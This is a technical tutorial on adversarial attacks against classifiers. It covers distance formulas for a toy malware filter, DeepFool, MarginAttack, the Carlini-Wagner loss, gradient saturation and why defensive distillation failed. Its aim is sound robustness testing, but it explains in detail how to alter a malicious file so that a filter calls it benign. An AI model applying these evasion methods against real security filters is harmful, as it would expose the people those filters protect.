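A change δ to the features changes the score by w·δ, because the bias stays where it is. To reach the threshold the attacker needs w·δ = −m. Hölder's inequality then gives m ≤ ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, so the change must have a size of at least m/‖w‖_q. That rules out anything smaller. To finish the proof, we need a change of exactly this size that works, and there is one for each norm:

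- In L2, take δ = −(m/‖w‖₂²) × w, which changes each feature in proportion to its weight.
- In L∞, take δ = −(m/‖w‖₁) × sign(w), which changes every feature by the same amount.
- In L1, change only the feature with the largest weight in absolute value, by −m/w_j.

Substituting any of these into w·δ gives −m. For the norms in between, feature i changes in proportion to |w_i|^(q−1). *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) credits this result to a 1997 paper by Melachrinoudis.

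For the example file, the three answers are quite different edits:

| Norm | Distance | Change to (φ₁, φ₂, φ₃) | Features at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.167 | (−0.778, +0.389, −0.778) | (0.722, 0.889, 0.222) |
| L∞ | 0.7 | (−0.7, +0.7, −0.7) | (0.8, 1.2, 0.3) |
| L1 | 1.75 | (−1.75, 0, 0) | (−0.25, 0.5, 1) |

The L2 attacker mostly removes script and scrambled content, and makes the layout look slightly more like an office document. The L∞ attacker changes all three features equally, since the limit applies only to the largest change and changing the others by the same amount doesn't increase it. The L1 attacker leaves the layout alone because the layout's weight is only half as large as the other two.

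The L1 answer in the table requires a negative amount of script, which a file can't contain. The formula ignores limits of this kind. Here the limit doesn't change the distance, because φ₁ and φ₃ have equal weights and the attacker can split the change between them. The change (−1, 0, −0.75) also has an L1 norm of 1.75 and leaves the features at (0.5, 0.5, 0.25). Limits on the features can increase the distance but never reduce it. For example, an attacker who can add content but not remove it has to raise φ₂ by 3.5.

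Chan comments that the L2 direction is the fastest and that the L∞ direction is not optimal, which is true only when the change is measured in L2. The L2 answer above has an L∞ norm of 0.778, so an attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.75 would fail with it and succeed with the L∞ answer.

Rescaling the score changes the margin but not the distance, because it multiplies m and ‖w‖* by the same factor. Moving the threshold does change the distance. With a threshold of 2, the margin is 1.5 and the L2 distance drops to 0.5.

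The number of inputs also matters, particularly in L∞. Suppose a linear score has 100 weights, each of size 0.1, and a margin of 3.5. Its L∞ distance is 0.35. With 10,000 such weights and the same margin, the L∞ distance falls to 0.0035 because many tiny changes add up. The L2 distance falls from 3.5 to 0.35, while the L1 distance stays at 35. A small L∞ distance for an image classifier may therefore mostly reflect the number of pixels.

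### When the features are learned

An attacker of a neural network edits the input x, not the features computed from it, so the relevant quantity is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, ∇g(x). This gradient lists how fast the score changes as each input value, such as a pixel, changes. By the chain rule, it combines each feature's weight with that feature's response to the input. A feature with a large weight doesn't help the attacker if no allowed edit changes it.

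For a small change δ, the score is approximately

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ.

This has the same form as a linear score, with ∇g(x) in place of w, so m/‖∇g(x)‖* is an estimate of the distance. The estimate is only local because the gradient changes as the input moves.

A small invented filter shows the size of the error. Suppose the attacker can edit two numbers, u and v, and the score is g = u² + v − 1.5, a weighted sum of the features u² and v that is not linear in u. The input (2, 1) scores 3.5. The gradient there is (2u, 1) = (4, 1), with an L2 norm of 4.123, so the estimated distance to the boundary is 3.5/4.123 = 0.849. The nearest boundary point is (1, 0.5), at a distance of 1.118. The estimate is 24% too low because the score gets flatter as u falls. If the score got steeper toward the boundary, the estimate would be too high, and a tester who only has the gradient at the starting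 point can't tell which case applies.

### DeepFool: repeating the linear step

The natural remedy is to take the step, recompute the gradient and try again. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this into a minimum-distance attack on deep networks. For two classes and the L2 norm it works as follows:

1. Compute the score and its gradient at the current input.
2. Pretend that the score is linear with that gradient, and move to the nearest point where this linear version equals 0. The move is −(g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖₂²) × ∇g(x).
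3. Check the classifier's decision. If it hasn't changed, go back to step 1 from the new input.
4. Add up all the moves and multiply the total by 1.02.

The last step is there because the procedure often ends up on the boundary instead of crossing it. On the invented filter it does exactly that:

| Moves so far | Input (u, v) | Score | Length of next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 3.5 | 0.849 |
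| 1 | (1.176, 0.794) | 0.678 | 0.265 |
| 2 | (0.932, 0.690) | 0.060 | 0.028 |
| 3 | (0.908, 0.677) | 0.0006 | – |

After three moves, the total change has a length of 1.139. The overshoot increases this to 1.162 and brings the score to −0.045, which puts the filter's confidence in "benign" at just over 51%.

DeepFool's answer is slightly larger than the true distance of 1.118. Under the linear approximation, each step takes the shortest path to the boundary from the current input, but no step corrects the path to keep it close to the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and may not find the smallest change. Any change that flips the decision proves only that the distance is no greater than the size of that change. A smaller one may exist, so a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

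On GoogLeNet, an image network trained on ImageNet, DeepFool's average change was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm. The fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss, needed 4.7%. Part of this gap arose because the experimenters gave the sign method a single step size per dataset, large enough to fool 90% of the images, so many images received a bigger change than they needed. The sign method also suits L∞ better than L2. In L∞, DeepFool's advantage was smaller, roughly a factor of two to three on four smaller image networks.

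DeepFool's main advantage over the optimization method that Szegedy and colleagues had used was speed. On one CIFAR-10 network, the two methods found changes of almost the same size (2.3% and 2.4%), but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and the older method took more than 50.

The choice of attack can change the conclusion of a test. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network further on images from the sign method, then measured its robustness with both attacks. The sign method exaggerated the effect of this training and did not show that robustness had dropped after the first pass through the data.

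### Zero-confidence attacks

In *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019) use "zero-confidence" for any attack that seeks the smallest change that flips the decision, because the results usually lie on the boundary. The name can mislead because a binary classifier's reported confidence at the boundary is one half, even though its score there is zero.

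Their attack, MarginAttack, alternates between two moves. The restoration move goes towards the boundary, much as DeepFool does in L2. The projection move, a correction that DeepFool lacks, then goes back towards the original input while keeping the score roughly constant.

On the invented filter, suppose DeepFool has reached (0.908, 0.677), at a distance of 1.139 from the start. A full-length projection move along the tangent to the boundary leads to (1.025, 0.463) and raises the score slightly, to 0.015, because the boundary curves away from the tangent. A restoration move then leads to (1.020, 0.460), at a distance of 1.119. This extra pair of moves removes nearly all of DeepFool's error. MarginAttack takes shorter steps, which shrink over time. Zhang and colleagues' convergence proof applies only once the method is in a suitable neighbourhood of a locally best answer, so another part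 of the boundary could still be closer.

They compared attacks by counting how many images each could flip within a given L2 distance. The Carlini-Wagner attack in these results handles the trade-off between the size of the change and misclassification by searching for the best multiplier between them, and it was the most accurate method of this kind at the time. Its figures here use ten search steps:

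| Attack | Handwritten digits (MNIST), distance 1.41 | CIFAR-10, distance 25 | Seconds per batch, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 52.6% | 21 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 63.2% | 71.8% | 350 |
| MarginAttack | 66.3% | 73.9% | 51 |

(Pixels run from 0 to 1 for MNIST and from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, so the two distances are not comparable.)

At the CIFAR-10 distance in the table, a tester using only DeepFool would have reported 47% of the images as safe, but MarginAttack could flip the decision on all but 26%. The timings come from a separate run with fewer iterations for the Carlini-Wagner attack, so they don't show how long that attack took to reach its success rates in the table.

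Zhang and colleagues also entered MarginAttack in a public challenge to attack a digit classifier that its developers had trained on adversarial examples. The competing attacks all worked within a fixed L∞ budget of 0.3, whereas MarginAttack searched for the smallest change that flipped the decision and then checked whether it fitted the budget. Its success rate was 11.16%, just below the best result of 11.21%, so the two approaches performed almost equally well on this well-defended classifier. A minimum-distance attack can estimate an input's distance to the decision boundary in one run, while a fixed-budget attack needs several runs at different budgets.

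These figures rank the attacks of 2019, so they don't show which is strongest now. Whichever attacks are current, it is safer to run several on every input and keep the smallest successful change. The size of any successful change is an upper limit on the size of the smallest change that works, so adding an attack can only make the measurement more accurate.

### High confidence on a clean input doesn't mean a large distance

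Ranking inputs by confidence is not a reliable substitute for running the attack. A file that the filter calls malicious with 99.9% confidence can still be close to the boundary because, as the formula shows, the distance depends on the slope as well as the margin. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) state this point as a theorem in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. For any margin, any positive training loss and any steepness, there is a classifier and an input with a larger margin, a smaller loss and greater steepness near the input. Steepness here means the local Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points within some radius of the input.

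The proof constructs the classifier. Fix an input x₀ and a direction u of length 1, and let the score be

g(z) = A − n × (z − x₀)·u.

At x₀ the score is A. Moving a distance s along u lowers it by n × s, so the steepness is n. We can choose A and n independently, making A as large as we like for confidence and n as large as we like for steepness.

The theorem is about steepness, not distance, but this score is linear, so the L2 distance from x₀ to the boundary is A/n. With A = 6.907, the classifier is 99.9% confident at x₀ whatever the value of n, but the boundary is 6.907 away if n = 1 and only 0.0069 away if n = 1,000.

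A steep score doesn't imply a short distance to the boundary. For example, with A = 1,000,000 and n = 1,000, the boundary is 1,000 away. The paper illustrates its argument with a "hidden cliff", a region near a safe-looking input where the output suddenly changes, but the classifier in the proof is equally steep everywhere. The theorem proves that such classifiers exist, not that training tends to produce them.

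The paper's experiments give indirect evidence about trained networks. Asante and colleagues compared ways of choosing which 20% of training images to attack during training. On CIFAR-10, choosing by margin gave 31.9% accuracy under attack, no better than choosing at random, while choosing the images whose outputs changed most under harmless edits such as flips and crops gave 38.5%. On CIFAR-100, choosing by margin did beat random choice (12.8% against 10.2%). So the margin may carry some information about which inputs are fragile, but not reliably, and none of these runs measured distances.

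Steepness is more useful to a tester who can prove an upper limit on it. If the score changes by at most L per unit of L2 distance everywhere within radius r, no change smaller than both r and m/L can flip the decision. For the invented filter, the slope stays below 5.392 within 0.649 of the starting point, and m/L is 3.5/5.392, or 0.649. The smallest change that flips the decision is therefore between 0.649 and the 1.139 that DeepFool found. Trying a few edits and recording the steepest change doesn't prove an upper limit, because an untried edit could be steeper.

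### When a flip is not an error

Any flip counts as a success in a minimum-distance attack, even when the true label has also changed. For example, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarged the change that made a network classify an image of a handwritten "1" as a "7", and the digit itself came to look like a 7.

Vilucchio and colleagues work out how much of a linear classifier's vulnerability remains once such changes are excluded. Their consistent attacks must leave the true classifier's score unchanged. If the true score is also linear, with weights w_true, this means that the change must be at right angles to w_true. The attacker can then use only the part of w that is itself at right angles to w_true, which we can call w_⊥. In L2, the distance becomes

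m / ‖w_⊥‖₂ instead of m / ‖w‖₂.

(For other norms, the divisor is the smallest dual norm that w − μ × w_true can have for any number μ.)

Suppose a file's true maliciousness depends only on its script and scrambled content, weighted equally, so w_true = (1, 0, 1). The mail filter's weights split into (2, 0, 2), which is parallel to w_true, and (0, −1, 0), which is perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has a norm of 1, so the consistent distance is 3.5, three times the ordinary L2 distance of 1.167. The attack raises φ₂ by 3.5, which disguises the layout and leaves the harmful content unchanged. The ordinary L2 attack was shorter because it also removed script and scrambled content, which made the file less malicious.

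If a filter's weights pointed exactly along w_true, w_⊥ would be zero and no consistent attack on the filter would exist at any budget, though its ordinary distance would still be finite. Partial alignment gives a modest benefit at first. The consistent L2 distance is 15% larger than the ordinary one when the correlation between the two sets of weights is 0.5, 2.3 times as large when it is 0.9, and about 7 times as large when it is 0.99.

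The main result is that, in high dimensions, classifiers remain very vulnerable even when attacks cannot change the true score. For Gaussian inputs, Vilucchio and colleagues derive the exact probability that a consistent attack exists. With inputs of typical length 1, equal variance in every direction, an L2 budget of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 22% for 10 dimensions, 61% for 100 and 99% for 1,000. For typical dense weights and a fixed budget, it approaches 1 as the dimension grows unless the alignment is perfect, though sparse weights can behave differently. More training data improves the alignment, but under the paper's main assumptions no finite amount makes it perfect.

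The effect of adding parameters depends on what the tester counts. One measure counts every input the classifier gets wrong after a consistent attack, including those it already got wrong. A second counts only inputs that were right before the attack and wrong after it. Over the range that Vilucchio and colleagues plotted, the first measure fell as the model grew, while the second stayed flat or rose slightly. For extremely large models, the theory predicts that both trends reverse. The claim that a bigger model is "more robust" is therefore incomplete unless the tester specifies whether inputs that were already misclassified count as successful attacks.

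These results assume Gaussian inputs and a known true score, but no operator of a malware filter knows the true score. An attacker may also be able to remove some script, which lowers the true score, and still deliver a working attack, so the shortest label-preserving change for the example file is between 1.167 and 3.5. With real malware, an operator can check whether a change preserves the label by running the altered file and seeing if it still does damage.

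## Finding the change that reaches a chosen confidence

Suppose an attacker wants the filter to call the example file benign with 95% confidence. The attacker must lower the file's score from 3.5 to −2.944. An attacker who only wanted to flip the verdict would have the same task if the operator moved the decision threshold from 0 to −2.944. In general, reaching a confidence target c is equivalent to flipping the verdict of the same classifier with its threshold lowered by logit(c). This holds for any score function, so an attacker can turn any minimum-distance attack into a high-confidence attack by adding logit(c) to the score and running the attack as before.

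For a linear score, the distance formula carries over as well. The score now has to fall by m + logit(c), which gives

distance = (m + logit(c)) / ‖w‖* = (m / ‖w‖*) × (1 + logit(c)/m).

The first factor is the cost of a flip and the second is a multiplier for confidence. The weights are the same as before, so the best direction is too, and the attacker simply goes further along it. For the example file, the costs are:

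| Norm | Flip | 95% "benign" | 99% "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.167 | 2.148 | 2.698 |
| L∞ | 0.7 | 1.289 | 1.619 |
| L1 | 1.75 | 3.222 | 4.048 |

In every norm, 95% confidence costs 1.84 times as much as a flip and 99% costs 2.31 times as much. The multiplier varies a lot between files because it depends on the starting margin:

| Starting confidence in "malicious" | Starting margin | Multiplier for 95% "benign" | Multiplier for 99% "benign" |
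|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| 80% | 1.386 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 97.1% (the example file) | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 99.9% | 6.907 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

A file with a larger multiplier can still need a smaller total drop to reach the target. The file that starts at 60% needs a total drop of 5.0 to reach 99%, while the example file needs 8.1. The 60% file has a high multiplier because it needs only a very small drop to flip, so an average of multipliers over many files mostly reflects the files closest to the threshold.

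The formula assumes a decision threshold of 0. For any other threshold t, the multiplier is 1 + (t + logit(c))/m, because the starting margin m is measured from t while the confidence target stays at a score of −logit(c). With t = 2, flipping the example file takes an L2 change of 0.5, but reaching 95% confidence still takes 2.148, or 4.3 times as much. If t is below −logit(c), the filter still flags a file that has just reached the confidence target, so the attacker must lower the score further, below t.

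Limits on the features can matter at high confidence even if they made no difference to the flip. The L2 attack removes scrambled content, and none is left once the score reaches −1, at 73% confidence. Beyond that point the formula gives a negative amount of scrambled content. If script and scrambled content can't go below zero, the smallest change that reaches 95% removes all of both and raises φ₂, the resemblance to an office document, by 1.444. Its L2 size is 2.310, compared with 2.148 without the limits. For 99% the size is 3.582, compared with 2.698, because the attacker can only keep raising φ₂, which has the smallest weight.

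### When the score is curved

When the score is curved, the multiplier no longer applies and the best direction can change. Two examples with a single editable number, x, show how.

Let the score be g(x) = 3·tanh(x), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. An input at x = 1 scores 2.285, and the attacker can flip its classification by moving it to x = 0, a distance of 1. Under the linear rule, reaching 95% confidence would take a distance of 2.29. The actual distance is 3.34, because the score flattens out and the attacker has to move the input to x = −2.34. No move can reach 99% confidence, which requires a score of −4.595, because this score never goes below −3, which corresponds to 95.3% confidence.

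In the second example, the score has a different shape on each side of the starting point, x = 0:

- To the left, g = 2 + 2x down to x = −1.5, and then stays flat at −1.
- To the right, g = 2 − x.

The input scores 2. The nearest flip is on the left, at a distance of 1. The slope on the right is half as steep, so the boundary there is 2 away. But confidence on the left never exceeds 73%, so an attacker who wants 95% has to go right, to x = 4.94. The required change jumps from 1.5 on the left for 73% confidence to more than 3 on the right for anything slightly higher. An attacker who finds the nearest flip and keeps going in the same direction ends up on the flat stretch, where the gradient is zero and the search stops.

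Biggio and colleagues describe this problem in their work on support vector machines. Gradient descent can end in a flat region far from any training data, where the classifier's behaviour is more or less arbitrary. To avoid this, they add a term to the attack's objective that rewards similarity to known benign examples. They demonstrated its effect on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Without the term, the score fell quickly but the altered 3 looked little like a 7. Adding the term slowed the fall and turned the image into a mixture of the two digits, which makes it less clear that the true label was still "3". They also warn that the term can lead the attack away from successful solutions in regions without training data, especially when the budget is tight.

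For the two-variable filter from the DeepFool example, g = u² + v − 1.5, the attacker moves the threshold by adding 2.944 to the score, then runs DeepFool from (2, 1) as before. After four moves, DeepFool is within 0.001 of the target, at a distance of 3.162 from the start. The nearest point with 95% confidence is (0.328, −1.552), at a distance of 3.051, so DeepFool's error is 3.6%, up from 1.9% for the flip. The linear rule's prediction of 2.06 is much less accurate.

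Some evidence suggests that trained networks are roughly linear over short distances. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked 1,000 test images from each of two datasets and followed the straight line from each original to its altered version. The network's pre-softmax output for the wrong class rose almost linearly along this line, with a correlation above 0.9. This supports the linear rule between the original image and the altered one, but a high-confidence attack has to go further, where the rule may fail. For example, the score 3·tanh(x) has a correlation of 0.99 with x between the starting point and the boundary but levels off soon afterwards.

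### Three ways to set the problem

An attacker who cares about both distance and confidence can set the problem in three ways:

1. **Least distance for a given confidence:** minimize ‖δ‖ subject to g(x + δ) ≤ −logit(c).
2. **Greatest confidence for a given budget:** minimize g(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.
3. **A weighted sum:** minimize ‖δ‖² + λ·f(x + δ), where f is a penalty that falls as the attack approaches its goal and λ is a positive weight.

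For a linear score, the first two are the same calculation in opposite directions. A budget of ε lowers the score by ε × ‖w‖*. An L2 budget of 2 lowers the example file's score to −2.5, which gives 92.4% confidence in "benign", and a budget of 2.148 gives 95%. A budget of 1 lowers the score only to 0.5, so the verdict doesn't change.

Biggio and colleagues solve the second problem for curved scores with a loop. The attacker takes a step of fixed length down the gradient and, if the new point is outside the budget, moves it back to the edge. The loop ends when a step brings almost no improvement. The same correction can enforce other limits, such as the add-only rule for PDF files. For problems with more than two classes, Biggio and Roli replace the score with the gap between the highest score among the wrong classes and the score of the true class.

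The choice between the first two depends on what the tester wants to vary. One least-distance run at 95% gives every file's distance, so the tester can count successes at any budget. The tester can instead count successes at any target from one greatest-confidence run at a budget of 2, which gives every file's confidence. Biggio and Roli prefer greatest-confidence attacks for security testing and say that minimal changes support guarantees only about an average level of change. That objection is fair when a report gives only the mean distance, but less convincing when it gives every file's distance, because the share of files with a distance below ε is the success rate at budget ε.

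The weighted sum is popular because it puts no hard constraint on the classifier's output, so ordinary optimization software can handle it, but the attacker has to find a suitable λ. In the two-sided example, suppose the target is 95% and f is the score, with a floor at −2.944 so that lowering the score further doesn't improve the sum. For every λ below 11.4, the best solution is on the left, where 95% is out of reach. Above 11.4, it is on the right. Even with a large λ, a gradient search that starts slightly to the left of zero will go left and stay there. Carlini and Wagner reduce this risk by starting the search from several random points near the original input.

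### The Carlini-Wagner loss

The best-known weighted sum comes from Carlini and Wagner's paper. For L2, it minimizes

‖x′ − x‖₂² + λ·f(x′), where f(x′) = max( max Z_i(x′) − Z_target(x′), −κ ).

Here x′ is the altered input, Z_i is the network's output for class i before the softmax, and the inner maximum runs over every class except the target. The terms work as follows:

- The squared distance ‖x′ − x‖₂² keeps the change small.
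- max Z_i is the output of the target's strongest rival.
- Subtracting Z_target gives the rival's lead. It is positive while the attack is failing, zero at a tie and negative once the target class is ahead.
- The outer maximum puts a floor under the loss at −κ. Once the target leads by κ, a bigger lead earns nothing, and the optimizer can only improve the total by shrinking the change.

Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 in their main experiments, so the attack searches for the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision. They also write x′ as ½(tanh(v) + 1) and search over v, which keeps every pixel between 0 and 1.

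For a binary classifier with "benign" as the target, the rival class's lead is the score g(x′), so the loss becomes max(g(x′), −κ). A confidence target of c corresponds to κ = logit(c). In the example file, κ is 2.944. With λ = 0.5, the optimizer stops at a score of 1.25, because beyond that point the distance term grows faster than the weighted loss falls. With λ = 1, it stops at −1. With λ = 1.432 or higher, it stops at −2.944, with the smallest change that reaches that score. Without the floor at −κ, λ = 2 would have taken the score to −5.5 and made the change larger than necessary.

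On a real network, a large λ does make the result worse, because the search moves quickly towards misclassification and the distance term has little effect. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that their attack rarely succeeded when λ was below 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1, but with larger changes. They therefore used a binary search to find the smallest λ that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting change was within 5% of the smallest they found with any λ, and in 98% it was within 30%.

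Converting κ to a probability takes more care when there are more than two classes. If the target leads each of the other K − 1 classes by at least κ, the softmax gives it a probability of at least

1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−κ)).

The probability equals this minimum when all the rivals are tied. The same κ therefore guarantees very different confidence in different problems:

| Classes | Guaranteed probability at κ = 5 | κ that guarantees 95% |
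|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.993 | 2.944 |
| 10 | 0.943 | 5.142 |
| 1,000 | 0.129 | 9.851 |

The last column is logit(c) + ln(K − 1). With a thousand classes, an example made at κ = 5 could have a confidence of only 13% if the other 999 classes tied, or close to 99.3% if one of them had a much larger output than the rest. The guarantee applies only when the loss has reached −κ, so the tester should check the final outputs instead of relying on the setting. Like the score, κ depends on the scale of the outputs, so κ = 5 is a much weaker requirement for a network whose outputs are a hundred times larger. Carlini and Wagner used larger values of κ to make examples that also fool a second network.

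### Why the attack should follow the score

The lowest score and the highest probability of "benign" occur at the same input, but the score is easier to optimize. The gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) × ∇g(x), and the first factor, the sigmoid's slope, almost disappears when the classifier is confident. Training losses have a similar problem. The usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a label. An attacker can raise it for the correct label or lower it for the desired label. This table gives the size of the factor that multiplies ∇g(x) in each case:

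| What the attack follows | At score 20 | At score 3.5 | At score 0 | At score −2.944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The probability | 0.000000002 | 0.028 | 0.25 | 0.048 |
| Cross-entropy for "malicious", upwards | 0.000000002 | 0.029 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Cross-entropy for "benign", downwards | 1.0 | 0.971 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Raising the loss on the correct label gives a weak gradient at the start, when a direction is most useful. Lowering the loss on the desired label gives a strong gradient at first, but it weakens as confidence in "benign" rises, which is a disadvantage for an attacker with a high target. Optimizing the score directly avoids both problems because the classifier's confidence doesn't scale down its gradient.

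All four gradients lie along the same line because the classifier has only one score. A method that uses only the gradient's sign, or rescales the gradient to a fixed length, therefore takes the same step whichever of the four gradients it uses, until the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The computed sigmoid is exactly 1 above a score of about 8 in 16-bit arithmetic, 17 in 32-bit and 37 in 64-bit. The computed value of 1 − p is then 0, and the attack has no direction to follow. Computing 1 − p directly as σ(−g) postpones the problem to higher scores, because floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near 0 than near 1.

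In a weighted sum, the size of the gradient matters long before it rounds to zero. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on handwritten digits, including these three:

| Loss | Success, random target | Mean L2 distance | Success, hardest target | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of outputs before the softmax | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
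| Difference of probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |

(The distances average successful attacks only, so the small numbers in the last row come from the easiest images.)

They explain that no single λ suits a loss whose slope changes so much. Near the original image the slope is tiny, so λ has to be huge before the search moves. A little further on the slope is large, and the same λ makes distance negligible in the search. They needed an average λ of a million for a loss based on the target's probability alone. Taking a logarithm can correct much of this problem, and another of the seven losses, based on the logarithm of the target's probability, did nearly as well as the best one.

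The rounding problem still affects tests of newer defences. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, which made a standard 100-step attack ineffective. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant changed none of its decisions but gave a much more accurate measure of its robustness. A tester can check a binary classifier the same way, by dividing its score by 10 or 100 and repeating the attack. If the success rate rises, the first result was partly an artefact. When the attack has a confidence target, the tester must also divide the target score by the same constant.

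Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, choose that constant automatically. At each step they divide the outputs by the current gap between the top two classes, which makes the gap 1, and then multiply by a factor T. An earlier version of the method used T = 1, and the 2025 paper derives the T that minimizes the worst rounding error. For two classes and an attack that has not yet succeeded, their expression gives T ≈ 1.28. The slope at T = 1 is 97% of the slope at T ≈ 1.28, so the new value makes little difference to a binary filter. They report stronger attacks than with cross-entropy or the Carlini-Wagner loss on three image datasets. With a binary classifier, the attacker can avoid the problem by following g.

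Rounding also hides how far an attack has gone. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) altered a photograph of an arctic fox until an ImageNet network called it a radio. Three versions had a reported confidence of 1, but their raw outputs for "radio" were about 100, 500 and 4,000. The highest raw output for any class on a genuine validation image was about 52, so a check on these values could have caught all three.

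### The case of defensive distillation

A well-known defence owed much of its apparent success to attacks that followed the probability. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a procedure called defensive distillation:

1. Train a network with its outputs divided by a high temperature T before the softmax.
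2. Use this network, at the same temperature, to label the training examples with probabilities.
3. Train a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the second network.

Defensive distillation cut the success rate of Papernot and colleagues' attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰, which they took as a sign that the network had become smoother. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) added a test with the fast gradient sign method on digits, where the success rate fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% at T = 100.

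Carlini and Wagner traced the tiny gradients to the change of temperature in the last step. During training, the second network has to produce outputs about T times larger than usual because they are then divided by T, but in deployment this division is left out. At T = 100, the absolute values of the outputs for an image added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. The softmax then gave one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and in most cases the other probabilities and the gradient rounded to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic.

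Multiplying the mail filter's weights and bias by 100 has the same effect. The example file then scores 350, where the slope of the sigmoid is about 10⁻¹⁵². That rounds to zero in single precision, so an attack on the probability can't start. Yet flipping the label still takes an L2 change of 1.167, as it does after any rescaling, and reaching 95% confidence now takes only 1.176.

Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image they tried against the distilled networks, in all three norms they tested. They also trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relationship between temperature and the mean L2 distance to an adversarial example (the correlation was −0.05). Distillation did increase the mean L2 distance for random targets, from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call this almost no added value, which seems a little harsh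 for an 80% increase on CIFAR-10, but it is far less protection than the original success rates implied.

Saturation doesn't explain every failed attack. An older attack that already used the outputs before the softmax failed because it weighted changes in all classes equally, including those with no chance of being predicted. The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner divided the outputs by T, and they could not explain why. Removing saturation is therefore a necessary check, but the tester also needs a strong attack.

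A 2017 proposal repeated this mistake in another form when it deliberately drove a network's internal units into their flat regions so that gradients would be zero or numerically unstable. *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) reported that a simple, more stable estimate of the gradient was enough to make the fast gradient sign method highly successful again.

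### A sharp limit on κ in a CT-imaging model

*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when an attacker keeps raising the required margin. The attacked network rates how clearly a faint object is visible in CT scans of a plastic test object. It imitates human observers who rated the scans from 0 (no object) to 3 (object certainly present).

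They found that the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate on these ratings stayed nearly constant up to κ of about 0.5 and then dropped sharply. They explain that below 0.5, the examples the optimizer found already had a larger margin than κ required, so raising κ excluded none of them, while above 0.5, the optimizer could not achieve the required margin. They used κ = 0.01 for the main tests, where the attack changed the rating in 52% of cases.

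The second part resembles the 3·tanh(x) example, where the score's limited range makes some confidence targets unreachable. The network has a single sigmoid output between 0 and 1, and Balli and colleagues had to construct four "pseudo-logits" from it to run the attack. The limited output probably limits the range of margins, although an optimizer that stops too early would produce the same drop. The first part is more surprising, because on a smooth score, an attack that found the smallest possible change would stop with a margin of about κ. A larger margin suggests that the changes were larger than necessary or that the constructed outputs change in jumps.

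The value 0.5 doesn't carry over to other classifiers. With four classes, the conversion formula would turn it into a guaranteed probability of 0.35, but the formula requires outputs that feed a softmax, and these outputs don't. To find such a limit for a given filter, a tester has to raise κ step by step on that filter and record both the success rate and the size of the changes.

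## How extra confidence helps an attack survive a moved threshold or an unseen classifier

If the attacker knows the filter exactly and the filter never changes, extra confidence is wasted effort. A file that scores −0.1 gets through just as well as one at −2.944, and it needs a smaller change. The extra margin helps when the filter that receives the file differs from the one the attacker worked on, either because the operator moved the threshold or because the attacker only had a surrogate.

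### A lower threshold undoes a bare flip

Suppose the attacker stops once the example file scores −0.1, after an L2 change of 1.2. The filter then assigns "malicious" a probability of 0.475, just under the threshold of 0.5. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.2, which corresponds to a score of −1.386, the filter flags the file again. Reaching that score takes an L2 change of 1.629. If the attacker instead pushes the file to −2.944, with an L2 change of 2.148, it keeps getting through until the threshold falls to 0.05.

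Biggio and colleagues made this argument in their 2013 evasion paper, where they say attacks that only just flip the label are "easily thwarted" by a slight change of threshold. They therefore assume an attacker who lowers the score as far as the budget allows. In their 2014 chapter on support vector machines, they add that assuming such an attacker gives a worst-case bound for the classifier, and that a stricter threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms.

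How many more depends on how many benign files score between the old threshold and the new one. For illustration, suppose the benign files' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1.5:

| Threshold (probability) | Threshold (score) | L2 change that reaches it | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.167 | 0.38% |
| 0.475 | −0.1 | 1.2 | 0.47% |
| 0.2 | −1.386 | 1.629 | 4.1% |
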